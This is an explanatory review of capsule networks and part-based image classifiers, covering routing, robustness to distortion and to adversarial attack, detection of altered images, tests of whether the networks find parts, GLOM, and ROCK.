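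In the first round, each part gives half of its output to each digit. The 9 receives $\tfrac12(2,0) + \tfrac12(2,0) = (2,0)$, which squashing shortens to $(0.8, 0)$. The 6 receives $(1,1)$, which shrinks to $(0.47, 0.47)$, a vector of length 0.67. Each part's agreement with the 9 is $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$, and its agreement with the 6 is $0.47 \times 2$, or about 0.94. Each part's share for the 9 therefore rises to $e^{1.6}/(e^{1.6}+e^{0.94})$, or about 0.66. Two more rounds widen the difference:

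| Round | Share each part gives to the 9 | Length of the 9 capsule | Length of the 6 capsule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.16 |

Sabour and colleagues recommend three rounds. The two digits in the example have the same parts, so only the arrangement can separate them.

Training uses a margin loss, which penalizes each digit capsule separately:

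$$L_k = T_k \max(0,\, 0.9 - \lVert v_k\rVert)^2 + 0.5\,(1-T_k)\max(0,\, \lVert v_k\rVert - 0.1)^2.$$

Here $T_k$ is 1 if digit $k$ is in the picture and 0 otherwise. A capsule of length 0.8 adds 0.01 to the loss if its digit is present and 0.245 if it is absent. Because each digit has its own loss, the network can learn to detect two digits in one picture.

The network also has a decoder for reconstructing the input. During training, the decoder receives only the capsule of the correct digit, with the other nine set to zero, and a small extra loss penalizes differences between the reconstruction and the input. This class-conditional reconstruction pushes the capsule to record how the digit looks as well as which digit it is.

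### Distorted digits

The capsule network misclassified 0.25% of ordinary MNIST digits, while a conventional network with more than four times as many parameters misclassified 0.39%. Sabour and colleagues also tested both kinds of network on AffNIST, a set of MNIST digits with small affine distortions, such as rotation, stretching and slanting. For this test, they trained the networks on digits that they had shifted within the image but not otherwise distorted. They stopped training when the networks reached about 99.2% accuracy on undistorted digits, so that neither began with an advantage. The capsule network then classified 79% of the AffNIST digits correctly, and the conventional network 66%.

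The two networks differed in several ways besides capsules, so this result may not be evidence for part-based recognition. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) changed these differences one at a time. They also built a very simple network for comparison. It starts with the same two layers of feature detectors as the capsule network, then applies global average pooling, which replaces each detector's responses across the picture with their average. A final layer picks the digit from these averages. All the networks below had about 99.2% accuracy on undistorted digits.

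| Network | Accuracy on AffNIST |
|---|---|
| Original conventional baseline | 66% |
| Capsule network | 79% |
| Capsule network without routing | 81.8% |
| Capsule network with shared matrices | 89.0% |
| Capsule network with shared matrices, without routing | 93.2% |
| Plain network with global average pooling | 94.1% |

The plain network did best with 5.3 million parameters, compared with 13.5 million for the original capsule network. Later capsule designs came close to it, and one from 2018 scored 93.1%, so capsules can do well on this test but aren't necessary for it.

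Sharing the matrices helped the capsule network most. In the original, each primary capsule has its own matrices, so what the network learns about a stroke in one place doesn't necessarily carry over to another. When the capsules share matrices and there is no routing, the calculation is much the same as global average pooling. Gu, Tresp and Hu explain the gain by this similarity. Pooling discards the position of each feature, which capsules were designed to keep. The plain network has no separate stage that puts parts together, but it can still detect some of their arrangement because each of its features covers a patch of 17 by 17 pixels, and an undistorted digit fits in a box of 20 by 20.

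In further experiments, the researchers trained the networks without stopping early. They started from the capsule network with shared matrices and no routing, which scored 93.6% on AffNIST, and changed one component at a time:

- Adding routing lowered the score to 90.1%.
- Giving each capsule its own matrices lowered it to 80.5%.
- Removing the squashing function lowered it to 80.4%, partly because the network then had trouble learning even the undistorted digits.
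- Removing the decoder made almost no difference (93.5%).
- Replacing the margin loss with the usual cross-entropy loss raised it slightly, to 94.7%.

Gu, Tresp and Hu attribute the capsule network's original 13-point advantage over the conventional baseline to the size of the feature detectors, which were 9 pixels wide in the capsule network and 5 in the baseline. Their figures only partly support this. With detectors 3 pixels wide, the baseline did slightly better, but the capsule network was ahead by about 4 points at a width of 5 and about 9 points at a width of 7. Something else in the capsule network's design probably helped too, though it wasn't routing.

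### Overlapping digits and readable features

Routing did help when two digits overlapped. Sabour and colleagues found that their network had an error rate of 5.2% on such images, compared with 8.1% for a conventional network. In the experiments of Gu, Tresp and Hu, removing routing cut accuracy from 93.3% to 90.1%, and sharing the matrices cut it to 86.4%. Global average pooling did badly on this task because it mixes the evidence for both digits. But a conventional network with large detectors and no pooling reached 97.1% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the capsule network. Gu, Tresp and Hu conclude that the capsule network's success on this task comes from its greater capacity to fit complicated patterns. They acknowledge that no single conventional network beat it on every task.

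The capsules also seemed easier to inspect. Sabour and colleagues varied the sixteen numbers in a digit capsule one at a time and looked at how the decoder's image changed. One number almost always controlled the width of the digit, and others controlled stroke thickness or the size of the loop in a 6.

Gu, Tresp and Hu measured how strongly the response to a change, such as a rotation, was concentrated in a few of these numbers. The capsule network scored 0.003 for rotation and 0.046 for vertical movement (higher means more concentrated). A conventional network with squashing and the same kind of decoder scored 0.033 and 0.319. The readable features therefore came from squashing and the decoder, and routing made them less distinct. Neither study tested whether these features help people predict the network's answers. The features also describe the whole digit, so they don't show which parts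 the network used.

### Attacking the capsules

Gu, Tresp and Hu chose not to test adversarial attacks, because the contest between attacks and defenses made it hard to reach a firm conclusion. Their paper is therefore not evidence that capsules fail to resist such attacks, though its title makes it easy to cite that way.

The claim that capsule networks resist attacks goes back to a second capsule design that Hinton, Sabour and Frosst published in 2018. It represents the pose as a matrix and uses a different routing procedure, called EM routing. In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) summarize earlier findings that capsule networks were more robust than conventional ones to white-box attacks, but just as weak against black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't see inside the network. That combination is a warning sign of gradient masking. *Effectiveness of the Recent Advances in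 Capsule Networks* (2022) likewise concludes that the white-box attacks on EM routing were probably too weak.

Capsule networks also showed little resistance to attack in some early tests. *Increasing the adversarial robustness and explainability of capsule networks with γ-capsules* (2018) tested the original routing and EM routing on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing. Under a one-step attack with epsilon at 0.1 of the pixel range (about 26/255), accuracy was 25% with the original routing and 2% with EM routing.

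Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, compared capsule and conventional networks with nearly equal accuracy on unaltered images, such as 88.2% for both on CIFAR-10. They measured the average size of the change each attack made, without setting a limit (epsilon) on it. The size of a change is the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixels. A larger average means the network is harder to fool.

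| Attack | MNIST: conventional | MNIST: capsule | CIFAR-10: conventional | CIFAR-10: capsule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.40 | 1.82 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Boundary | 3.07 | 3.26 | 1.38 | 0.72 |
| DeepFool | 1.07 | 2.02 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Universal | 6.71 | 11.45 | 2.45 | 2.70 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change to a picture that produces a chosen wrong answer, and DeepFool searches for the smallest change that produces any wrong answer. The universal attack searches for one pattern that causes wrong answers on many pictures. These three attacks use the network's gradients, while the boundary attack uses only its answers.

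Capsule networks were harder to fool than conventional ones on MNIST under every attack, but easier to fool on CIFAR-10 under every attack except the universal one. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the result depended on the attack. DeepFool needed changes about twice as large for the capsule network (0.80 against 0.41), but the boundary attack needed smaller ones (1.88 against 2.42). This could mean that the capsule network's gradients are less useful to an attacker. Michels and colleagues conclude that good enough attacks fool capsule networks as easily as conventional ones, which fits the CIFAR-10 results better than the MNIST ones.

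*CapsAttacks* (2019) found that, on traffic signs, a capsule network resisted a black-box attack better than a five-layer conventional network but slightly worse than a nine-layer one.

### Going around the routing

Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, suspected that routing was hiding useful gradients, and designed an attack specifically for capsules to test this. They compared ResNet-18, a common conventional network, with a capsule network that used ResNet-18 to extract its primary capsules. Both had about 92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. A standard PGD attack with epsilon at about 8/255 reduced accuracy to 0% for ResNet-18 and 17.3% for the capsule network.

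The vote attack computes the gradient without routing. It averages all the votes for each class with equal weight, squashes the average, and changes the pixels to lower the correct class's score relative to the others. When the researchers ran the altered pictures through the complete network, including routing, accuracy fell to 4.83%. On SVHN, the same method lowered accuracy from 34.8% to 8.1%.

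An attack can also fail because its loss function is poorly chosen. When Gu, Wu and Tresp attacked a capsule network by computing a separate loss for each vote and averaging the losses, the network kept 43.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, because a few very strong votes dominated the gradient. Testing only that version would have made the network seem quite robust.

The researchers also found that on unaltered pictures, most votes for the correct class pointed roughly the same way as its final capsule. Under the standard attack, most of these votes were at right angles to the capsule and contributed almost nothing, while the votes for the leading wrong class grew stronger. Requiring many parts to agree therefore gave limited protection against an attacker who could change every pixel.

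Adversarial training removed most of what was left of the advantage. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD:

| Network and target of the attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, final scores | 0% | 43.9% |
| Capsule network, output capsules | 17.3% | 45.5% |
| Capsule network, votes | 4.8% | 43.7% |

The adversarially trained capsule network also had lower clean accuracy than ResNet-18, at 75.0% compared with 79.5%. Including vote attacks in its training raised its accuracy under the vote attack to only 44.1%. On SVHN, even with this extra training, it scored 34.9%, slightly below ResNet-18's 36.1%.

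Another result points to gradient masking. Gu, Wu and Tresp altered pictures to fool ResNet-18, and these also fooled the capsule network 97.5% of the time. Attacking the capsule network's output capsules directly was less effective, leaving 17.3% of its answers correct. However, transfer was unusually easy here because the capsule network contained the same kind of ResNet-18.

The capsule network's tolerance of distortion didn't make it more resistant to attack either. Small random shifts and rotations of up to 15 degrees lowered its clean accuracy only to 86.1%, but its accuracy fell from 17.3% to 5.8% under the standard attack and to 1.2% under the vote attack.

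### A study that favors capsules

Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023) reached a more favorable conclusion in *RobCaps*. They compared DeepCaps, a deeper capsule network, with ResNet20, a small conventional network, and with a conventional network of the same depth as DeepCaps. On CIFAR-10, a PGD attack with epsilon at 0.005 (about 1.3/255) left DeepCaps with 37.5% accuracy and ResNet20 with 1.4%. On traffic signs, with epsilon at about 5/255, DeepCaps kept 50.4% accuracy and ResNet20 kept 19.0%. DeepCaps also beat the network of the same depth on both datasets, which is better evidence that something about capsules helped because depth can't explain the difference.

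On MNIST the order was reversed. With epsilon at about 13/255, DeepCaps kept only 1.2% accuracy, while ResNet20 kept 86.8%. Results on distorted pictures were also mixed. DeepCaps did worse than ResNet20 on AffNIST (87.6% against 96.4%) and on distorted traffic signs, but better on distorted CIFAR-10 (78.7% against 75.8%). Marchisio and colleagues think that capsules become useful as pictures become more complex. But Michels and colleagues found roughly the opposite pattern under attack, with capsules doing better on MNIST and worse on CIFAR-10, so complexity can't be the whole explanation.

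The choice of attack probably accounts for much of the disagreement with Gu, Wu and Tresp. Marchisio and colleagues used standard PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks, which follow gradients through the whole capsule network, and never tried an attack on the votes. Capsules had also done better under standard PGD in the vote-attack study. On CIFAR-10, Marchisio and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack for at most five steps, very few for a method that searches gradually for a small change. It still fooled every network every time, but after so few steps, the size of the change may reflect how quickly the attack makes progress more than how robust the network is.

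Something besides routing may also mislead standard attacks. Marchisio and colleagues also tested DeepCaps with a single round of routing, which gives all votes equal weight. If routing hides gradients, this version should be easier to attack. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell faster under PGD, but the Carlini–Wagner attack needed larger changes to the image, 0.46 instead of 0.34. Squashing may also play a part, because a capsule's output length levels off as its input gets longer. When the total input has length 10, the output already has length 0.99, so a small change in the input's length hardly affects it.

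A fairer test would apply adversarial training to both DeepCaps and the network of matching depth, then attack the votes as well as the final answers. Marchisio and colleagues found that adversarial training made DeepCaps more robust, but they compared it only with DeepCaps that had no such training. Until someone runs the fairer test, the best evidence is the vote-attack study, where capsule and conventional networks were about equally robust after adversarial training. Gu, Wu and Tresp warned against calling capsules more robust even when their capsule network scored 4.83% and the other network 0%, because the capsule network had more parameters and a better attack might lower its score further.

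### Catching attacks by redrawing the picture

Frosst and colleagues used the decoder for another defense, which tries to detect altered pictures even when the network gets them wrong. The decoder redraws each picture from the winning capsule. If an attacker has altered a 4 so that the network answers "1", the decoder draws something like a 1, which doesn't match the input. The detector flags any picture that differs from its redrawing by more than a set threshold. They set the threshold so that it wrongly flags 5% of unaltered pictures.

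Qin, Frosst and colleagues tested this more thoroughly in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019). They reported the undetected rate, the share of attacks that both fool the classifier and escape the detector. On MNIST, standard PGD fooled the capsule network on 99% of pictures, but its undetected rate rounded to 0%. The Carlini–Wagner attack had an undetected rate of 19%.

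These attacks weren't designed to avoid detection. Qin and colleagues therefore designed an adaptive attack, which alternates between steps that make the classifier's answer worse and steps that bring the decoder's drawing closer to the input. The table shows the undetected rates, counting any wrong answer as a success. The conventional network has a similar decoder, which also receives only the features of the winning class.

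| Pictures | Capsule network | Conventional network with a decoder |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 37.9% | 87.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 75.5% | 86.0% |
| SVHN | 97.5% | 99.5% |

The detector worked fairly well on MNIST but hardly at all on house numbers. Qin and colleagues point to two likely reasons. The detector compares images pixel by pixel, which is a poor measure of how similar two color photographs look. The decoder also has to reconstruct the whole picture, including any background, from a capsule that is supposed to describe only one object.

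They also argued that the undetected rate can make the defense look worse than it is. Many of the altered house numbers that fooled the capsule network looked like the digit it reported. An answer of "0" is hardly a mistake if a person would also read the altered picture as a 0.

In the follow-up *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Qin, Frosst and colleagues tried to make this happen more often. They added two checks to the threshold. One flags a picture if another class's capsule would have produced a closer drawing. The other feeds the drawing back into the classifier and flags the picture if the answer changes. On CIFAR-10 with epsilon at 8/255, an adaptive attack aimed at chosen wrong answers went undetected 28.9% of the time. Adaptive attacks on two earlier detectors of other kinds had gone undetected about 98% of the time.

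Qin and colleagues then asked people to label 1,500 pictures from SVHN, with five people labeling each picture. The attacks used an epsilon of 16/255. When black-box attacks had fooled the researchers' network undetected, people saw the attacker's chosen digit in 69.7% of the pictures, compared with 14.3% for a conventional network. White-box attacks produced such pictures less often. On CIFAR-10, the altered pictures became hard to recognize but did not reliably look like the attacker's chosen class.

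This benefit may not have much to do with parts. The decoder works from a capsule for the whole digit, and the same method also gives conventional networks some protection. In the SVHN version of the 2020 network, routing ran for only one round, so every vote had equal weight.

Gu, Wu and Tresp later combined the vote attack with the adaptive attack on the 2019 detector. On MNIST, the undetected rate rose from 57.8% to 67.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, it rose from 78.2% to 86.1%, compared with 81.2% for a conventional network with the same kind of decoder, so the capsule network lost its advantage as a detector there once the attacker stopped following gradients through the routing. They did not test the 2020 version with its three checks, so it is unknown whether its better results would survive the vote attack.

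### Capsules in 2025 and 2026

Most of this dispute dates from 2017 to 2023, and the networks in it are small by current standards. Sabour and colleagues had already noticed that capsules perform poorly on images with varied backgrounds, because they tend to model everything in the image. An ensemble of seven of their networks had a 10.6% error rate on CIFAR-10, about the same as the first conventional networks tested on it.

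Researchers still build capsule networks for particular tasks. *Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules* (2026) uses one to recognize fruit, and its routing, margin loss and decoder are much like those used in 2017. *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) still describes resistance to attack as an inherent advantage of capsules, citing papers from 2021 to 2023.

Newer tests add little evidence that capsules make networks more robust. *MSPCaps* (2025) tests a network that extracts capsules at several scales on CIFAR-10, using one-step and ten-step attacks that were not designed for capsules. The large version kept high accuracy as the attacks grew stronger. The smallest version was less accurate than the original capsule network once epsilon passed 0.01 (about 2.6/255), which the paper attributes to its small number of parameters. Because versions of the same design differed so much, it is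 hard to credit capsules alone for the large version's robustness.

*Modern GLOM* (2026) keeps the goals of capsule networks but removes routing and the matrices that turn parts into votes for a whole. It develops a later idea of Hinton's for representing parts and wholes. It argues that routing makes training too difficult, because a network with $N$ parts and $M$ wholes must determine $N \times M$ assignments. Instead, each part predicts its own copy of the whole.

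Work on distorted pictures has moved toward pooling, as the results of Gu, Tresp and Hu would suggest. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) uses global average pooling to make an existing conventional network less sensitive to where an object appears. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) extends pooling from shifts to general affine distortions and proves limits on how much a distortion can change the network's features. In experiments on synthetic data with few training examples, its networks outperformed conventional ones trained on distorted copies of the pictures.

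## Whether capsule networks find parts at all

Capsule networks were about as easy to fool as conventional networks when both were trained similarly and the attack targeted the capsules' votes. This result counts against part-based recognition only if capsules represent parts.

Testing whether capsule networks find parts requires pictures whose true parts are known. Labeling parts in photographs is expensive, and people can disagree about what counts as a part. *SynDaCaTE* (Levi and van der Wilk, 2025) avoided both problems by using a program to draw the pictures and record every part exactly.

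### Lines, characters and words

The smallest parts in SynDaCaTE are straight lines. Up to four lines make a character, and several characters make a word. There are ten types of character and ten types of word. Each line has six parameters: the coordinates of its two ends, its thickness and its brightness. The pose of a character or word has eight parameters, including its position, size, rotation and slant. To make a picture, the program chooses an object and its pose, works out where each line must go, and draws the lines in a 100 by 100 pixel grayscale image.

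Levi and van der Wilk divide recognition into two steps. Image-to-parts means working out the parts and their poses from the pixels. Parts-to-wholes means working out the objects from those parts. Routing by agreement is a method for parts-to-wholes, and it can't succeed if the capsules below it have found the wrong parts. A test that goes straight from images to labels can't tell which step failed, so the dataset also has tasks that test the steps separately:

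| Task | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| ImToClass | Image of one character | Its class |
| ImToParts | Image of one character | The pose of each line |
| PreTrainedPartsToClass | Internal features of a network trained on ImToParts | The character's class |
| PartsToClass | True lines of one character | Its class |
| PartsToChars | True lines of one to three characters, in random order | The class and pose of the character that each line belongs to |
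| ImToChars | Image of one to three characters | The class and pose of each |
| Words | Image of one to three words | The class and pose of each |

Every task has 60,000 training and 10,000 test examples. Levi and van der Wilk report results for the first five tasks and ran each experiment with five random seeds.

### Where the capsule network falls behind

On ImToClass, a small modern convolutional network was much more accurate than CapsNet, the 2017 design with three rounds of routing, when training images were scarce. Both networks trained for 5,000 steps on sets of between 100 and 60,000 images.

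They then trained convolutional networks on ImToParts. When they redrew the lines predicted by the best network, the pictures were close to the originals but not perfect. They froze this network, fed it the images from ImToClass, and used the activity of its last hidden layer as the input for a new CapsNet and a new convolutional network. Both needed far fewer examples than when trained directly on images, and they performed about equally well.

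CapsNet caught up with the convolutional network when both received part information, which suggests that its main weakness is finding parts in pixels. If it were bad at combining parts, it should still have lagged behind. The result is also disappointing for routing, because CapsNet was designed to combine parts but did so no better than a convolutional network.

The evidence is indirect, since Levi and van der Wilk didn't try to read the lines from CapsNet's own capsules. They also used a public version of CapsNet with its default settings, and tuning might have helped it. The improvement also doesn't show that parts reduce the total amount of labeling. The frozen network had learned from 60,000 images in which every line was labeled, so a classifier trained on 100 of its outputs still benefited from those labels. The experiment does show that features learned for describing parts, without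 any class labels, are a good basis for classification.

Sabour and Hinton, two of the inventors of capsules, had already suspected this weakness. *Unsupervised Part Representation by Flow Capsules* (2020), which they wrote with others, attributes the limits of capsule networks to "an inability to learn effective low level part descriptions". It proposes training a network to estimate how parts move, so that it learns to pick them out in a single image. *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) gives the same explanation for the limits of capsule networks.

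### Combining parts with attention

Levi and van der Wilk had much more success on parts-to-wholes with a SetTransformer, a network designed for inputs with no natural order. Changing the order of the lines only changes the order of its answers. The network uses self-attention, which updates each line's vector with a weighted average of the vectors for all the lines. It computes the weights from the vectors themselves, so each line's vector can draw mostly on those of other lines in the same character.

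On PartsToChars, a SetTransformer with two or more attention layers had less than a tenth of the error of any other model. The other models included a network that handled each line separately, one that took all the lines as one long list, and one that gave every line the same summary of the whole set. With only one attention layer, the SetTransformer no longer had this large lead. Doubling the width of the one-layer version, which roughly quadruples the number of parameters, made little difference, so the second layer seems to matter for some reason other than size. Levi and van der Wilk left finding that reason for later work. They didn't run CapsNet on this task, so the tenfold lead is over simpler models, not routing.

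PartsToClass shows that giving a network the correct parts isn't enough for it to perform well. The network that received the true lines as one long list did badly at every training set size when trained for 5,000 steps. Training it for 50,000 steps helped only when it had many examples. The SetTransformer did well even with few examples.

Given these results, the failures of capsule networks are weaker evidence against part-based representations, because a network that finds parts poorly is not a good test of whether parts help. For the same reason, it is hard to credit parts when a capsule network does well.

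SynDaCaTE is a toy dataset, as Levi and van der Wilk acknowledge. Its only basic part is a straight line, and its pictures have no texture, shading, noise or depth. Finding lines in these pictures is far easier than finding a wing in a photograph. The training and test pictures come from the same distribution, so the experiments don't test systematic generalization. They also don't test the networks against adversarial attacks. The capsule results cover only the 2017 design, and later designs may find parts better.

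### Looking for a parse tree

Another way to check for parts is to look at the connections that routing creates. If capsules work as intended, these connections form a parse tree for each image, a diagram of which parts belong to which wholes. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) searched for such trees in 121 versions of CapsNet with one to eight routing layers, trained on digits or CIFAR-10.

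They first measured how much the connections change from image to image. Suppose a capsule can send its output to $n$ capsules in the layer above. Under perfect routing, it would send everything to one of them for each image, and would choose each equally often. Its share for any one target would then have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)},$$

which is 0.3 when $n = 10$. Dividing the actual standard deviation by this value gives a rate between 0 (fixed connections) and 1 (perfect routing). Multiplying the rate by $n$ gives a rough number of targets among which the capsule chooses.

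The table shows averages over ten networks trained on digits. Each had 16 capsules per layer, except for ten in the last.

| Connection between layers | Live capsules in the upper layer | Rate | Number of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 14.9 | 0.30 | 4.5 |
| 2 to 3 | 7.0 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| 3 to 4 | 5.9 | 0.30 | 1.8 |
| 4 to 5 | 10.0 | 0.38 | 3.8 |

Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that routing in the middle layers is almost static, but the rates there are not much lower than elsewhere. The number of targets is small mainly because so many capsules are dead, meaning they stay near zero for every image. In one network with five routing layers, 29 of the 32 capsules in a layer were dead, leaving three to represent ten digits.

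The way training adjusts the network explains why dead capsules don't recover. If $g_{ij}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W_{ij}u_i$, the vote of a capsule with output $u_i$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = g_{ij}\,u_i^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = \sum_j W_{ij}^{\top} g_{ij}.$$

Training hardly changes the matrix when the capsule's output is near zero, and hardly changes the output when the matrix is near zero, so a capsule gets stuck once both are small. Capsules in the last layer don't get stuck this way because the loss acts on them directly.

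Static connections alone wouldn't rule out parts, since a capsule that detects only wheels could correctly send its output to the car capsule every time. But in the networks in the table, all 16 primary capsules were active for every image, so none of them signaled a part that some digits have and others lack. Their lengths also changed when Mitterreiter and colleagues rotated, stretched or shifted a digit, although length is supposed to show only whether a part is present. The original 2017 network had the same problem. This fits the SynDaCaTE result that the problems begin at the step of finding parts.

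### Why the design doesn't scale

Adding layers made capsule networks less accurate, even though it should let them represent richer hierarchies. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy fell from 79% with two routing layers to 69% with four and 43% with six.

The original design also needs an enormous number of parameters for large images, because every primary capsule has a separate matrix for every class. Mitterreiter and colleagues calculate that its routing layer has 1.5 million parameters for MNIST and would need about 44 billion for ImageNet. Other ways of producing the primary capsules avoid this growth, but the most accurate capsule network that Mitterreiter and colleagues cite reached only 60% accuracy on ImageNet, at a time when the best other networks exceeded 90%.

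They also argue that routing lowers accuracy, but their tables support this only for digits. Replacing routing with equal shares raised accuracy in all 21 of the best designs for digits, for example from 88% to 92%. In the 21 best designs for CIFAR-10, routing did at least as well as equal shares, and some of the deeper networks failed almost completely without it.

### Sensitive to arrangement but hard to read

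Routing can make a network more sensitive to how parts are arranged, even if no capsule matches a recognizable part. In *Learning Compositional Structures for Deep Learning*, Venkataraman, Anand and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell faces from animals, then swapped the eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth within each test face. A network that depends on the arrangement should respond less strongly to the scrambled faces.

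| Network | Response to normal faces | Response to scrambled faces |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| Capsules with equal shares | 0.729 | 0.719 |
| Capsules with ordinary routing | 0.730 | 0.679 |
| Capsules pushed to choose one target | 0.714 | 0.391 |

The capsule networks in the table share one architecture. The last was trained with an extra penalty for spreading a capsule's output over several targets, and it was less accurate at telling faces from animals (96.6%, compared with nearly 100% for the others). Ordinary routing had only a small effect, and one of the other conventional networks responded almost as differently to the two sets of faces (0.632 and 0.592).

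The connections are not easy to read either. In *REM*, Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022) rounded the routing shares of a trained CapsNet to a few levels and counted the different patterns across 10,000 test digits. They found 8,147, nearly one per picture. The routing could still be almost static, because each pattern combines the shares of many primary capsules and a slight change in one can create a new pattern. But anyone looking for a typical parse tree for a 4 would find hundreds of them. Renzulli and colleagues made the patterns more regular by removing weak connections, and also produced fixed trees without losing accuracy. If one fixed tree works as well for every image, the network gains little from building a new one each time.

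### GLOM and its successors

In *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, Hinton (2021) traced the problem to reserving a capsule for each type of part. A car headlight and an eye can look alike. If they share a capsule, it can't indicate whether the whole is a car or a face, but with separate capsules the network can't reuse what it learns about one for the other.

Hinton proposed an alternative called GLOM, which he described as an imaginary system. Each small region of the image has a stack of vectors, one for each level of the hierarchy. A region on a nostril might have vectors for the nostril, the nose, the face and the person. All the regions on the same nose should settle on nearly the same nose vector, forming what Hinton calls an island. At each step, a vector becomes a weighted average of its previous value, a prediction from the level below, a prediction from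 the level above, and the vectors at the same level in nearby regions. Nearby vectors count more if they are similar to the one being updated. The islands show which regions belong together, so GLOM needs no routing.

Tests of GLOM, like tests of capsules, leave open whether it can find parts in pixels. *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts* (Culp, Sabour and Hinton, 2022) gave a simplified version the exact positions and shapes of ellipses, five to an object, instead of pixels. With 20 types of object, this version's error in predicting an object's pose and type was nearly 400 times smaller than that of a basic network. Culp and colleagues noted that they still needed to compare it with a transformer, and the SynDaCaTE results suggest that a transformer would be a much stronger baseline than the basic network.

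Garau, Bisagno and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks*, built a version that starts from pixels. It misclassified 41% of images in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, compared with 82% for CapsNet and about 28% for conventional networks that had also trained on ImageNet. They showed its islands in a few example pictures but didn't measure how well the islands matched true parts. They consider attention essential for forming islands, yet removing it barely changed the error on CIFAR-10 (from 12.8% to 12.7%), so accuracy doesn't seem to depend on the islands.

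The Asynchronous Perception Machine is a later network inspired by GLOM. In *Asynchronous Perception Machine for Test Time Training*, Modi and Rawat (2024) had it adapt to each test image by imitating the features of a large pretrained model. ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.6% for the pretrained model alone to 84.6%, but the experiment didn't test whether the network found parts. In *Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies* (2026), they report that this first version failed when they tried to make it label image regions.

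Their new version labels every pixel of a face at five levels, from parts such as the upper lip to the whole face. It labeled 92% of pixels correctly at the finest level and 98% at the coarsest on the one example face for which they give figures. They plan to publish fuller measurements separately. They defined the hierarchy by hand and trained the network on labels for every level, so it didn't discover the parts itself. The coarser levels merge the finer ones, for example both eyes into "eyes", so an ordinary network that labeled the finest parts could produce the rest from a lookup table.

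## Classifiers that segment an object into parts first

Capsule networks have trouble finding parts. Designers can avoid this problem by training a network on pictures in which people have outlined the parts. The network learns part segmentation, which means labeling each pixel with the part it belongs to. Two teams built classifiers this way at about the same time. In ROCK, Li and colleagues apply hand-written rules to the parts. In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2023) train a second, very small network to classify the object from its parts.

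### How ROCK scores a picture

ROCK's segmenter is a modified ResNet-50 that divides a picture into a 28 by 28 grid. For each cell, it assigns a probability to the background and to every part of every class. It learns only from part labels, which are separate for each class.

ROCK then processes one class at a time. For "bird", it labels a cell as background if the background's probability is at least as high as the combined probability of all the bird parts. Otherwise it labels the cell as the most probable bird part. Segmenters often mislabel stray patches, so ROCK keeps only the largest connected region for each part.

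Next, ROCK applies its linkage rules, which list the parts of each class that should touch. A rule matches if the regions of its two parts join into one connected region. Its strength $P_r$ is the sum, over all the cells in both regions, of the probability of the most likely part. The score for class $c$ is

$$S_c = \frac{\sum_r N_r\, m_r\, P_r}{\sum_r N_r},$$

where $m_r$ is 1 if rule $r$ matches and 0 if it doesn't, and $N_r$ is the number of times that link occurs in the training pictures. Links that are rarely visible therefore count for little. The class with the highest score wins.

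In a made-up example, the segmenter finds a bird's head (total probability 8), torso (27) and wing (6), but the legs are out of sight.

| Link | Occurrences in training | Match? | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and torso | 900 | Yes | 8 + 27 = 35 |
| Torso and wing | 500 | Yes | 27 + 6 = 33 |
| Torso and legs | 600 | No | – |

The score for "bird" is $(900 \times 35 + 500 \times 33)/2000 = 24$. If an attacker opens a narrow gap between the head and the torso, the segmenter still finds both parts with almost the same confidence, but the most important link is gone and the score falls to about 8. If "cat" scored 10, the answer would change from "bird" to "cat".

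### Where ROCK's advantage comes from

Li and colleagues compared ROCK with a baseline that has the same modified ResNet-50 but is trained on class labels alone. On Pascal-Part-C, which has 8,609 pictures in ten classes, both networks had a clean accuracy of about 80%. With epsilon at 1/255, ROCK's accuracy fell to 28.2% under the strongest of the five adaptive attacks, which skips the check for touching regions and follows the gradient of the rest of the scoring formula. The baseline's accuracy fell to 5.4% under PGD.

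AutoAttack lowered the two figures to 23.3% and 3.9%. At 2/255, ROCK scored 5.7% and the baseline scored 0%. So without adversarial training, ROCK resists only very small changes, far below the 8/255 at which researchers often test defended networks.

Li and colleagues removed the components one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table shows robust accuracy and adds the matched baseline.

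| Version | Pascal-Part-C, 1/255 | Pascal-Part-C, 2/255 | PartImageNet-C, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched baseline, class labels only | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| Segments whole objects | 14.4% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| Segments parts, no linkage rules | 19.4% | 1.7% | 8.8% |
| Parts and rules, all rules weighted equally | 27.5% | 8.1% | 10.7% |
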